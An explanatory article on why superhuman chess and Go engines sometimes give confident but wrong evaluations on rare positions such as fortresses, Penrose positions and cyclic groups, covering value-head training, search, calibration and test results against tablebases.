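# Confident errors by superhuman game engines on rare positions

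## What an engine's evaluation means and when it counts as wrong

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Engines have been stronger than the best humans since the late 1990s in chess and since about 2016 in Go. Besides choosing moves, an engine gives each position a number for who is ahead and by how much. Players and commentators now treat that number as the nearest thing to a correct answer, and on ordinary positions they are right to. On a few rare kinds of position, the number is badly wrong, with no sign of the error. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, has rated large ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when the opponent was about to capture them. Chess engines have shown winning scores in blockaded positions where the stronger side can never make progress.

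An engine's evaluation is a kind of forecast. It can be a good forecast and still contradict the truth about the position, so calling it wrong takes some care.

### The games, and the true value of a position

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent removes it from the board. An empty point enclosed by a group is an eye. The opponent cannot fill two separate eyes at once, so a group with two eyes is safe. The survival of a group without two eyes depends on the fight around it, which is often a race between two entangled groups to fill each other's liberties first. Under the scoring rule in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper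 that introduced KataGo, players get one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus, the komi, of typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws.

A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a closed ring around other stones. Like any other group, it needs liberties or two eyes to survive, and a player who miscounts them can lose the whole ring in one move.

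In chess, the awkward case is the fortress, a position that the side with less material can hold indefinitely. Typically the pawns are locked together, the defender guards the few squares where the attacker could break in, and the attacker's extra rook or bishop is of no use. Under the fifty-move rule, a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a fortress ends in a draw if the defender maintains it.

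Chess and Go are deterministic and hide nothing from the players, so every position has a true value, the result under perfect play by both sides. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper on DeepMind's first AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) write this value as $v^*(s)$ for a position $s$. A program could in principle compute it by working through every possible continuation. But chess, with about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, has something like 10^123 sequences, and Go, with about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, has something like 10^360. Exact values are known only for chess positions with very few pieces, which databases called tablebases cover, and for positions simple enough that a person can prove the result. In all other positions, the engine's evaluation is an estimate.

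### What the network learns to forecast

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, follow a method that DeepMind published for AlphaGo Zero and then generalised as AlphaZero. A single neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, $p$, as a guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head gives the expected result of the game as a single number, $v$.

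Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training loop. The network starts with random weights, and the engine plays games against itself (self-play). At each position it runs a search, guided by the current network, which returns a probability $\pi$ for each move, and it picks its move from those. When the game ends, the program scores it as $z = +1$ or $-1$ from the point of view of the player to move. Every position goes into storage with its $\pi$ and its $z$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

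$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises the value head's errors in predicting the game's result, $z$. The second pulls the policy head towards the moves that the search favoured, and the last discourages large weights to reduce overfitting. The improved network then plays the next batch of games. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) sets $z$ to 0 for a draw. KataGo replaces the squared error in the first term with log loss, which penalises the head according to the probability it gave to the actual result.

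Suppose that similar positions turn up in a hundred self-play games and that the player to move wins eighty. The mean of $z$ is 0.6, and $v = 0.6$ is the output that makes the squared error smallest. Log loss likewise favours a stated win probability of 80%. So a well-trained value head gives the average result of games *that this engine plays against itself* from such positions. The AlphaGo paper is candid about the substitution. Its authors wanted $v^*$, settled for the value $v^{\rho}$ under their strongest policy $\rho$, and trained a network $v_\theta$ to approximate that:

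$$v_\theta(s) \approx v^{\rho}(s) \approx v^*(s).$$

Either approximation can fail. The network may mispredict the results of its self-play games, or it may predict them correctly when those results differ from the result of perfect play. For example, Black may have a forced win that requires one exact sequence of thirty moves, which the engine finds in only one game out of a hundred. White then wins 99% of the self-play games, so a 99% evaluation for White predicts self-play accurately even though White loses under perfect play.

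The label $z$ can also depend on the engine's own evaluations. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost, and these games were recorded as losses. Silver and colleagues checked for mistaken resignations by playing a tenth of the games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games would have been winnable. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Leela's developers have in some experiments trained the value head on the search's accumulated value instead of the game result. The standard target is still the final result, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the recent Leela network they study as trained on it.

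Game results are also scarce. Wu points out that a whole game yields "only one noisy binary result" for the value head, while the policy head gets a target from many moves. KataGo's main run in 2019 produced about 241 million training samples but only 4.2 million games. When the developers of the first AlphaGo trained its value network on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They fixed this by training on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Wu had KataGo predict more than the winner, including which player ends up owning each point of the board. When one misjudged corner loses a game, training can then correct the prediction for that corner.

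These cures make the value head better on the positions in the training set. Average the squared error over that set and each kind of position counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,\bigl(v_\theta(s) - \bar z(s)\bigr)^2 + \text{a constant},$$

where $\rho(s)$ here stands for the share of training positions of kind $s$ and $\bar z(s)$ for their mean result. If $\rho(s)$ is close to zero, an enormous error costs close to nothing. A position of a kind that was very rare or absent in training is an off-distribution position, and the value head's output there is whatever it happens to carry over from positions that look similar to the network.

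Self-play includes some deliberate variety. For the first thirty moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each candidate move. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into its policy's move probabilities for the current position. But the same engine played both sides, so every game still came from moves it rated as reasonable.

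### How the search turns forecasts into a verdict

The raw evaluation is the value head's output for a position, with no look-ahead. In play, the engine also searches. AlphaZero-style engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations from the root, one position at a time. For each move $a$ in each position $s$ of the tree, the search stores the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$; the average value found below it, $Q(s,a)$; and its probability from the policy head, $P(s,a)$.

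Each pass starts at the root and walks down the tree, choosing at every position the move with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} .$$

The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves to which the policy head gives high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds it to the tree with its move probabilities. The search then carries the position's value $v$ back up the path and updates every average. It reverses the sign at alternate levels because one player's gain is the other's loss. After a fixed number of passes, called visits, the engine plays the move it tried most often. The average at the root is the searched evaluation.

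That average changes slowly. Suppose that after 1,000 visits, 990 have ended in positions that the value head rates at 99%, and ten have gone deep enough to reach positions just after a disaster, which it rates at 1%. The searched evaluation is still 98%. The search will send later visits elsewhere if it can find something better, and it will lower the score if it can't, but many visits must reach the disaster before the score reflects it.

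The search also has to find the move that refutes a line, and whether it does depends on the policy head. Wu's version gives an untried move a starting value equal to the average of its parent position, minus a penalty of up to 0.2, and sets the constant $c$ to 1.1. Suppose the policy head gives a move a probability of 1 in 2,000, in a position whose plausible moves the search has already explored. The move's bonus is 1.1 × 0.0005 × √N, where N is the number of visits to that position, and it outweighs the full penalty only once √N passes about 364. The search therefore needs some 130,000 visits to the position before it tries the move. If the move is the refutation, an engine on a budget of a few thousand visits will never see it.

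Training can entrench the blind spot because the policy head guides the search and then learns from the search's visit counts. Wu noticed a mild case in informal tests. Random noise would lead the search to try a good move, but the move's first evaluation would be poor and the search would drop it. During training, KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to any root move that the search has tried.

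Search makes an engine much stronger in ordinary play. It raised the AlphaGo Zero network's Elo rating from 3,055, when the network played whichever move its policy head rated highest, to 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

### Leela, Stockfish and the units of evaluation

Leela Chess Zero follows this design, using a large network to evaluate relatively few positions. Stockfish, its main rival, uses a small network, which leaves time to search many more. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, describe this network, which replaced a hand-written formula in version 12, as a shallow one of four layers that its developers tuned for speed on an ordinary processor. In the 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which then still used the formula, AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million.

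The searches also combine their evaluations differently. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best move at every turn and skips branches that provably cannot change the result. The score at the root is therefore the score of the single position at the end of the best line for both sides. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue for averaging evaluations instead, because alpha-beta passes the largest error in the tree to the root, while errors in an average tend to cancel. That holds for errors that differ from one position to the next. If the engine misjudges the same ring or blockade in nearly every position the search reaches, the errors all point one way, and averaging does not cancel them.

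Engines report evaluations in different units. Chess programs have traditionally used pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) calls the unit arbitrary and uneven, since going from one pawn ahead to two usually turns the opponent's defensible position into a mostly lost one, while going from ten to eleven makes no difference. AlphaZero used an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Leela did the same until July 2019, and since then its value head has given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

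The split matters because an expected score of one half can mean either a very likely draw or real winning chances for both sides. In one drawn game of a 2020 computer championship final, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onward, while Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below one half until move 50, with real winning chances for both sides. In another drawn game from the same match, Leela rated a draw as overwhelmingly likely almost from the start.

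Chess software still uses pawn units, so Leela converts its expected scores to pawns. Under an earlier formula, recorded by the blog Chess for All Ages (2019), an expected score of 75% becomes +2.84 pawns and one of 99% becomes +54. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, centipawns are specific to each program, which may rescale its scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Leela and Stockfish have since adopted a common convention, in which +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of winning. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains the change and describes an option to enter the two players' ratings, since the same position has different winning chances at different levels of play.

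### Confident misevaluation

The true value of a position is a win, a loss or, in chess, a draw. A 70% evaluation of a lost position expresses uncertainty, and by itself is hardly worth calling an error. A confident misevaluation is an evaluation near certainty that contradicts the true value, such as 99% for a lost position or a score of many pawns for a drawn fortress.

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. A 50% forecast of a win has a log loss of 0.69 whether the game is won or lost. A 99% forecast has a log loss of 0.01 if the game is won and 4.6 if it is lost. Each additional nine adds 2.3 when the game is lost, so a 99.9% forecast has a log loss of 6.9. AlphaZero's squared error penalizes extreme errors less because it cannot exceed 4. On its scale from −1 to +1, a 99% chance of winning is 0.98, which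 gives a squared error of 3.92 if the game is lost, compared with 1 for an even forecast.

An engine that loses a game from a position it rated at 99% may have been winning and blundered later, so a single loss does not show that the evaluation was wrong. Showing the error requires knowing the position's true value, or at least finding a line of play from that position that defeats every reasonable defence.

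A natural check on an engine's percentages is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over a set of positions. If the engine rates many positions at 99%, the side it favours should win 99% of them. Suppose it gives that rating to a million positions, 100 of which contain a doomed cyclic group, and the favoured side loses all 100. If that side wins exactly 99% of the other 999,900, it has 989,901 wins, and the overall frequency is 98.99%.

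Nobody would notice the hundred failures in the overall win frequency, because they shift it by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is the standard error for a million independent games. The average log loss also barely changes, from 0.0560 nats without the cyclic positions to 0.0565 with them, so fixing all of them would reduce the training loss by less than 1%. On those hundred positions, the engine predicts a 99% chance of winning but wins none of the games.

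Calibration is measured over a set of positions, and the figure for a large set gives almost no information about a small part of it. A failure on a rare kind of position shows up only after someone knows about that kind and collects examples of it.

### What "superhuman" means

Engines are called superhuman because of their results against strong opponents. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol and 89–11 against AlphaGo Master. In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none.

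For most engines the evidence is a chain of such matches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) give one for KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. Whether an engine is superhuman also depends on how much it searches. They estimate that a strong KataGo network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and well above the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

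Each of these results is an average over the positions that arise when both players try to play well. Positions that both sides avoid, or that are simply rare, barely affect that average. Suppose an engine wins 75% of its games against some rival, and a blind spot that always loses it the game arises in one game out of 10,000. Its rating falls by less than a tenth of an Elo point, and a 100-game match has a 99% chance of never reaching the blind spot. Wang and colleagues distinguish average-case from worst-case performance, and ratings measure only the average. An opponent who aims for the blind spot, as the opponents they trained against KataGo do, can reach it in nearly every game.

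## Chess fortresses in engine matches and composed positions

Chess players found errors of this kind long before anyone trained an opponent to look for them. A player who is losing to an engine can sometimes give up more material, lock the position into a fortress and draw, while the engine still evaluates the game as won. *Achilles heel of Chess engines*, a 2018 post on the Leela Chess Zero blog, calls fortresses the biggest weakness that engines had left and lists more than twenty test positions in the hope that programs would one day solve them.

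Engines misjudge fortresses because of the material advantage. A side that is a queen ahead nearly always wins, so engines give it a high score. In a fortress, no sensible line of play loses the extra queen, so every position the search reaches gets much the same score. Neither Stockfish's search nor Leela's corrects the error.

A draw under the fifty-move rule would contradict the score, but the rule takes effect only after a hundred plies (a ply is a move by one side), so a search that stops earlier doesn't reach it. Repeating a position three times also draws the game, but a player with a queen and plenty of empty squares can avoid repetition for a long time.

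### A queen with no way in

A simple example comes from a junior tournament at Schilde in 1970. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025), a chess column in *The Spectator*, gives the moves. In chess notation, the letters a to h name the files (columns) from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the ranks (rows) from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a piece letter is a pawn move.

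Arshak Petrosian, playing White, had a winning position in which most of the pawns blocked each other. His opponent, Laszlo Hazai, put his queen on b6, where White's knight could take it.

- 46 Nxb6+ cxb6. White now has a queen against a bishop. From the b-file to the f-file, every white pawn faces a black pawn and cannot move.
- 47 h4 gxh4. If White waits instead, Black plays h5–h4 and closes the last open part of the board. White's pawn move clears the square h3, from which the queen could get into Black's position.
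- 48 Qd2 h3! 49 gxh3 h4. Black gives up a pawn to bring a white pawn back to h3, then blocks it there.

White's queen cannot get into Black's position. Black's pawns guard b4 and d4, Black's bishop on g3 blocks the g-file, and White's own pawns on f3 and h3 close the diagonals. The queen can attack a few black pawns, but each has a defender. White's king can get no farther than a4. Black moved his king back and forth between a7 and b7, kept the bishop on g3, and the players agreed to a draw after move 55.

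The position is therefore a draw once Black recaptures on b6, but it was a win for White before he took the queen. Guid and Bratko's *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012) cites the endgame specialist Mark Dvoretsky's winning plan, in which White leaves the black queen alone, brings his king to a4 and his knight to b3, and wins the pawn on a5. Every leading program of the time took the queen. Rybka, one of the strongest, scored White ahead by between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in the final position at every search depth from 2 to 20 plies, even though the position was drawn.

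Twenty plies is ten moves by each side, a fifth of what the fifty-move rule requires. White also has a spare pawn move, a3–a4, which would restart the count. According to a guess in Leela's 2018 post, traditional engines would need to look 80 plies ahead or more.

A network trained on self-play could in principle avoid this problem. It learns from finished games, so a fortress that holds until the fifty-move rule ends the game is recorded as a draw in the training data, even if that draw is too many moves away for any search to find. According to the same post, neural engines in 2018 were still just as bad at fortresses, but there was hope that more training games would teach them.

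### Scores that stop rising

Guid and Bratko suggest treating a high score that stops changing with search depth as a sign of a possible fortress. The score climbs in an ordinary winning position because a deeper search finds more of the win, but in a fortress it levels off, however high it is, because there is no further progress to find. Several moves also tend to get the same score in a fortress, since they all lead to the same aimless play.

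They tried it on twelve positions that Dvoretsky's endgame manual classifies as fortresses, using two leading programs, Rybka and Houdini, at depths from 2 to 20 plies. Both programs' scores levelled off in all twelve, though Houdini's fluctuated slightly. The check takes little computing time. For one position, an ordinary computer of the time scored every legal move to 12 plies in under ten seconds.

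All twelve positions were known fortresses, so the experiment does not measure how often a won position would be wrongly flagged as one. Two other examples in the paper show that this can happen. In one, White looks stuck behind a barrier but wins by sacrificing two of his three remaining pawns. Rybka's scores for its preferred moves stay flat to 20 plies, and on default settings it does not choose the breakthrough even at 30. Guid and Bratko suggest computing an exact score for every legal move and looking for a score that keeps rising, even if it starts low. With that setting, the breakthrough became Rybka's first choice at 17 plies.

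The other example is the king and rook against king ending, which beginners learn to win. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position in this ending the same score, 4.92, at any search depth of 4 plies or more. When it searched 10 plies deep, it failed to checkmate within fifty moves in 19 out of 100 games. A flat score means that the engine cannot find a way to make progress, which can happen even in a won position.

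Dann Corbit, a long-standing contributor to the computer-chess forum TalkChess, has tried building a related idea into the search itself. The code he posted in *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (Corbit, 2026) counts how many moves in a row have passed without the evaluation improving along the current line. When the count gets high, the engine prunes less and searches deeper. He gave no results on fortresses.

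### Stockfish against Leela, April 2025

A score that levels off can be used to detect a fortress only once the search has reached it. The defender's key move is often a sacrifice, which an engine rates as very bad until it has searched the moves that follow.

Stockfish played White against Leela on 8 April 2025, in game 15 of match 11 of the fourth Classical Cup, an engine tournament on Chess.com. By move 47 Stockfish had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Leela's king, and was about to win another pawn. According to McShane, Stockfish evaluated the position as "essentially a certain win". Leela gave up its queen for a knight with 47...Qxf5, and after 48 exf5 Bf6 Stockfish had a queen and two rooks against a rook, bishop and knight.

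In that position none of White's six pawns can move, because a black pawn or bishop blocks each one. The files and diagonals that White's queen and rooks would need all lead to blocked or guarded squares. Stockfish shuffled its pieces for the next 34 moves without a capture or a pawn move. At move 83 it gave up both rooks for a rook and a pawn, which let one of its pawns advance to f7 but no farther. The game ended as a draw by adjudication after 132 moves. McShane adds that people can readily see what Stockfish missed, but that Stockfish still won the match.

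Enthusiasts examined the game at once. In the TalkChess thread *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, Uski posted the full game score and an analysis by an older version of Leela, which rated the position at +0.85 for White after the queen sacrifice and +8.27 after the next-best defence. Engines commonly use a scale on which +1.00 means an even chance of winning, so +0.85 puts White's chance not far below one half. Leela's evaluation distinguished the saving move from the losing ones, but it was some way from a confident draw.

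Another user in the thread, Eelco de Groot, ran Promenade, a Stockfish derivative, on the position just before White's 47th move. Its score for White rose from +2.60 at depth 23 to +4.24 at depth 43, after searching 775 million positions, and none of the main lines it printed contained the queen sacrifice. Guid and Bratko's test would have classed this as an ordinary win, because the score rose with depth as it does in positions that are really won.

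Peter Martan ran Stockfish 17.1 on the position one move later, with Black to play. Analysing four moves side by side, it ranked the queen sacrifice first but still scored the position +3.12 for White. He then stepped through the game to move 81, where the score was +1.03, and back to the sacrifice, where it had fallen to +1.99 after 8.9 billion positions. The engine had found the right move without scoring the position as a draw, and Martan said that getting a score near zero was much harder than finding the move. These are single runs on home computers, and nobody has proved that the position is drawn. The case for a draw rests on the locked pawns and on Stockfish's failure to break through in 85 moves.

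Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report a similar game from an earlier Chess.com tournament. Leela, using a network they had trained, built a fortress from a lost position and drew. Stockfish evaluated the position at +7 in its own favor after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, trained on 500 million self-play games, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% without any search. It gave Leela a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing.

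In a third game, Leela trapped a white rook behind White's own pawns and went on to win. Stockfish's score turned against White only several moves after the trap. To test whether their network was responding to the trap, Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn that the trap depended on. This improved the material balance for Black, but the network's probability of a Black win fell from 40.3% to 17.1%. Trapped pieces, like fortresses, mislead an engine because it counts pieces that cannot do anything. Monroe and Chalmers picked these games to show what their networks do well, so the games are evidence that a network can learn such patterns, but not of how reliably it does so.

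Monroe and Chalmers say that a score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, but warn that Stockfish's scores are not direct probabilities. Rybka's 2012 score of 6.8 pawns was closer to a count of material, and it was correct as a count. Stockfish's modern score is tied to how often the engine wins its own games from positions with that score, and almost none of those games contain a fortress. Neither kind of score shows whether a particular position is won, although engines use the scores to choose their moves.

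*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the top engine, and offered it sacrifices. Rybka kept pressing for a win and eventually lost.

### Penrose positions

In 2017 the physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose published a chess puzzle as a way to study what is distinctive about the human brain. A class of compositions, called Penrose positions, is named after it. In these positions one side has far more material, but the extra pieces are all shut in or confined to squares of one colour, so people see a draw where engines tend to report an overwhelming advantage.

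In the original position, White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The pawns on the left of the board hem in Black's king, queen and rooks. All three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by leaving the pawns alone and keeping his king on light squares.

Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, altered this position piece by piece and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, evaluated each variant. All the variants below are draws.

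| Black's pieces, besides the king, two rooks and original pawns | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|
| Queen and one bishop | Draw |
| Queen and two bishops | Wrong |
| Queen, one bishop and three extra pawns | Draw |
| Queen, one bishop and four extra pawns | Wrong |
| Third rook and one bishop | Draw |
| Third rook and two bishops | Black wins |

The blockade is the same in every row, but the verdict changes once Black has enough extra material, as one would expect if the material count were causing the error. In another variant, with the white king and bishop in different places, Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for Black, although White has a forced checkmate in five moves.

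### AlphaZero on the Penrose and Challenge sets

The same team assembled two test sets. The Penrose set has 53 positions, which an engine must evaluate as a win (1), draw (0.5) or loss (0). Twenty-nine are two Penrose positions and their variations, 18 are other blocked positions that the team composed, and six are fortresses from the chess literature, including Hazai's. An answer counts as correct if the engine's evaluation after searching is within a set distance of the true value. The Challenge set has 15 multi-move puzzles in which an engine must find the right move at every step. In one of them, White gives up his bishops and pushes his pawns with check until they seal the board. Leela's 2018 list also includes this puzzle, as a classic that computers had not yet solved.

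The researchers trained a version of AlphaZero in less than a day. Searching each position with a million visits, it solved 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set. They then retrained it with one change, starting half of its self-play games from the normal starting position and half from a puzzle position, without the solution. The table gives the results of this change and of several cumulative refinements, followed by two tests on positions held out of training.

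| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also from later positions in each Challenge puzzle | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random choice of moves in training | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Fifty-move counter started at various values | 94.11% | 100% |
| Trained on 36 random Penrose-set positions, tested on the other 17 | – | 88.24% |
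| Trained on all but one Penrose family, tested on that family | – | 11.76% |

The counter refinement is directly relevant to how fortresses mislead engines. The team started some games with the fifty-move counter already as high as 80 plies, which put the draw as few as 20 plies away, within reach of the search. The network could then learn from those games that the position is a draw.

The 96% and 100% figures come from positions on which the engine had trained, so the two held-out tests are better evidence of what it learned. In the random split, most test positions closely resembled one in the training set, and the engine got 15 of 17 right. For the test in the last row, the team left the original Penrose position and all its variations out of training. The engine trained on the other 36 positions, which included the second Penrose family, the blocked positions and the fortresses from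 the literature, and then got 2 of 17 right. Zahavy and colleagues describe the first test as generalisation within the training distribution and the second as generalisation outside it.

Their list of solutions shows that 46 of the 53 positions are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would score 87% on the whole set and 15 out of 17 on the held-out family. The engine's result on the random split is no better than that, and it could have reached it by learning that positions of this sort are drawn. On the held-out family, it did not follow even that simple rule. The test is also small, since each position is worth almost six percentage points.

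The starting figure of 3.64% is less certain than it is usually taken to be. Elsewhere in the paper, an AlphaZero with a longer training run scores about 41% on the same set with the same million visits. The extra training may explain some of the gap, and so may the margin for a correct value, which the paper gives as both 0.25 and 0.1 without saying which applies to which experiment. The Challenge percentages are also multiples of one seventeenth, although the set is said to have 15 puzzles. The improvement from training on the puzzles is far too large for these discrepancies to explain.

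Zahavy and colleagues also looked at single evaluations. In the original Penrose position, where White has a king and four pawns against far more material, the ordinary AlphaZero's raw evaluation had White winning and its evaluation after search had White losing. In the other Penrose position, the raw evaluation again favoured the side with only pawns, but search corrected it to a draw. A bias towards material explains Stockfish's mistakes in the table of variants, but it cannot explain these raw evaluations, which erred in the opposite direction. They look more like a network's arbitrary output on a kind of position absent from its training. After training from the puzzles, both evaluations were right.

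The team concludes that the puzzles are hard because engines struggle to generalise to unfamiliar positions and to explore enough moves, and that they pose no fundamental or incomputable problem. The experiment supports this conclusion for the positions used in training, but it gives much less reason to expect that an engine that has learned one fortress will recognise a different one.

### A team of different players

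Since a single engine settles on one way of playing, Zahavy and colleagues asked whether a varied team would have fewer blind spots. They trained one network to act as ten players, with a label in the input to say which player it should be. Player 0 trained only to win. The others also earned a reward for putting their pieces in different places from their teammates:

$$r_d^i(s,a) = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi^i - \psi^{j}\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\,\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^{j}).$$

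Here $\phi(s,a)$ records where the pieces stand after move $a$ in position $s$, $\psi^i$ is the average of that record over player $i$'s games, and $j$ is the teammate whose average is closest. The last factor is large when a move puts pieces where player $i$ tends to have them and player $j$ does not. The first factor shrinks as the two averages grow further apart and reaches zero at a distance of $\ell_0$. Beyond that it turns negative and rewards moves that bring the averages closer, which stops a player from becoming different by playing badly.

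Each player searches the puzzle separately, and a rule based on the search statistics picks which player to trust. The team also computed an upper limit by counting a puzzle as solved if any player solved it. The following figures come from the longer training run, with 100 million visits per position.

| | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| Player 0 alone | 42.2% | 50.3% |
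| Team, player picked by rule | 42.2% | 49.7% |
| Team, any player correct | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Stockfish 15, 20 minutes per move | 51.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1, 20 minutes per move | 53.3% | 58.5% |

Most of the gain on the Penrose set came from player 0, which had trained against its varied teammates but was not rewarded for being different. Picking among the players added nothing. The upper limit rose by only a few points, even though ten players each had a chance at a question with three possible answers. It would have been much higher if the players had made independent mistakes, so their varied openings and piece placement did little to vary their judgement of fortresses. The gains were larger on the Challenge set and on 200 hard puzzles from TalkChess.

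In matches against AlphaZero, the team gained about 50 Elo points and player 0 alone gained about 30. The 74 starting positions were deliberately lopsided to produce more wins and losses. For each one, the team used the player that had done best from it in other games.

Crystal is a Stockfish derivative with code for detecting fortresses, so its 58.5% score is a fair indication of how much such code helped at the time. It beat Stockfish 15 by one position at 20 minutes per move. At two minutes, it led by more, 54.5% to 42.3%.

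### Engines of 2025 and 2026

Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and many of the screenshots of engine errors that still circulate are older. The Stockfish team claims that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". The developers credit refinements to the search, including "correction history", which adjusts evaluations according to patterns encountered during the search. That could help with fortresses, where the search repeatedly finds no progress behind the same locked pawns. The release announcement gives no test results for fortresses, and the Penrose set would be an obvious test.

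The closest thing to a current test is a March 2026 post by Martan in Corbit's thread. He tried three engines on a study that Didukh composed for a 2025 competition, in which the two sides start with equal material and White gives up a rook and a knight on the way to a draw. Leela and a development version of Stockfish from that month both found the first move. Leela's score reached a draw only once its main line ran as far as White's tenth move. Stockfish's did so at the eighth, and stayed there when Martan stepped back to the start. Crystal 9 showed an even score at a depth of 11 plies, gave Black a three-pawn advantage at 17, and settled on a draw after about 25 seconds with 30 processor threads. Newer engines seem to do better, but one enthusiast's test on a single study doesn't show by how much.

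Composers and players collected the positions in all of these tests because engines fail on them. Some could hardly arise in a game, and several of the blocked positions have more bishops than a normal game would ever produce. A failure rate of 43% on such positions therefore does not estimate how often an engine's winning score is wrong in ordinary play, and testing newer engines does not remove this limit. Most fortresses also have too many pieces for tablebases, so their "true" values rest on human analysis.

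Match games give a rough sense of how often such errors occur. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a blog post on the 100-game Top Chess Engine Championship final between Stockfish and Leela, highlights game 94, in which Stockfish's score showed a win while Leela's was close to zero. The post calls such large differences "quite rare" in recent finals. Two other games ended in queen-against-rook fortresses, and in one of them Stockfish's score showed a win for a while.

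Counting disagreements between two engines misses every fortress that both misjudge. The engines are also becoming less independent. Stockfish's developers say they can now train its network on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, so errors in Leela's evaluations of fortresses could carry over to Stockfish.

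## Evaluations checked against exact solutions

Tablebases, the databases of exact results, cover all chess endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and show which moves preserve each result. A researcher can run an engine on every position of an ending, or on a random sample, and count how often it is wrong. This gives an error rate for a whole class of positions, rather than for positions an expert picked because engines fail on them. In small games such as Connect Four, a solver (a program that computes exact values on demand) allows the same check.

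### Leela in small chess endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine endings with three or four pieces. They used every won position with at least one move that gives up the win, and every drawn position with at least one move that loses. They counted only these moves as mistakes, so Leela did not have to find the quickest win.

The test used two networks from the same training run. The strong one was the run's best up to May 2021, and the weak one came from near the start, after 60 updates from random play. Each network was tested without search, playing the policy head's top move, and with a search of 400 visits. Across about 20.6 million test positions from the six four-piece endings, the weak network made mistakes in 10.0% without search and 0.83% with it. The strong network's rates were 0.23% and 0.0035%.

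*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, adds larger searches and reports the strong network's mistakes in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king.

| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
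| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 |

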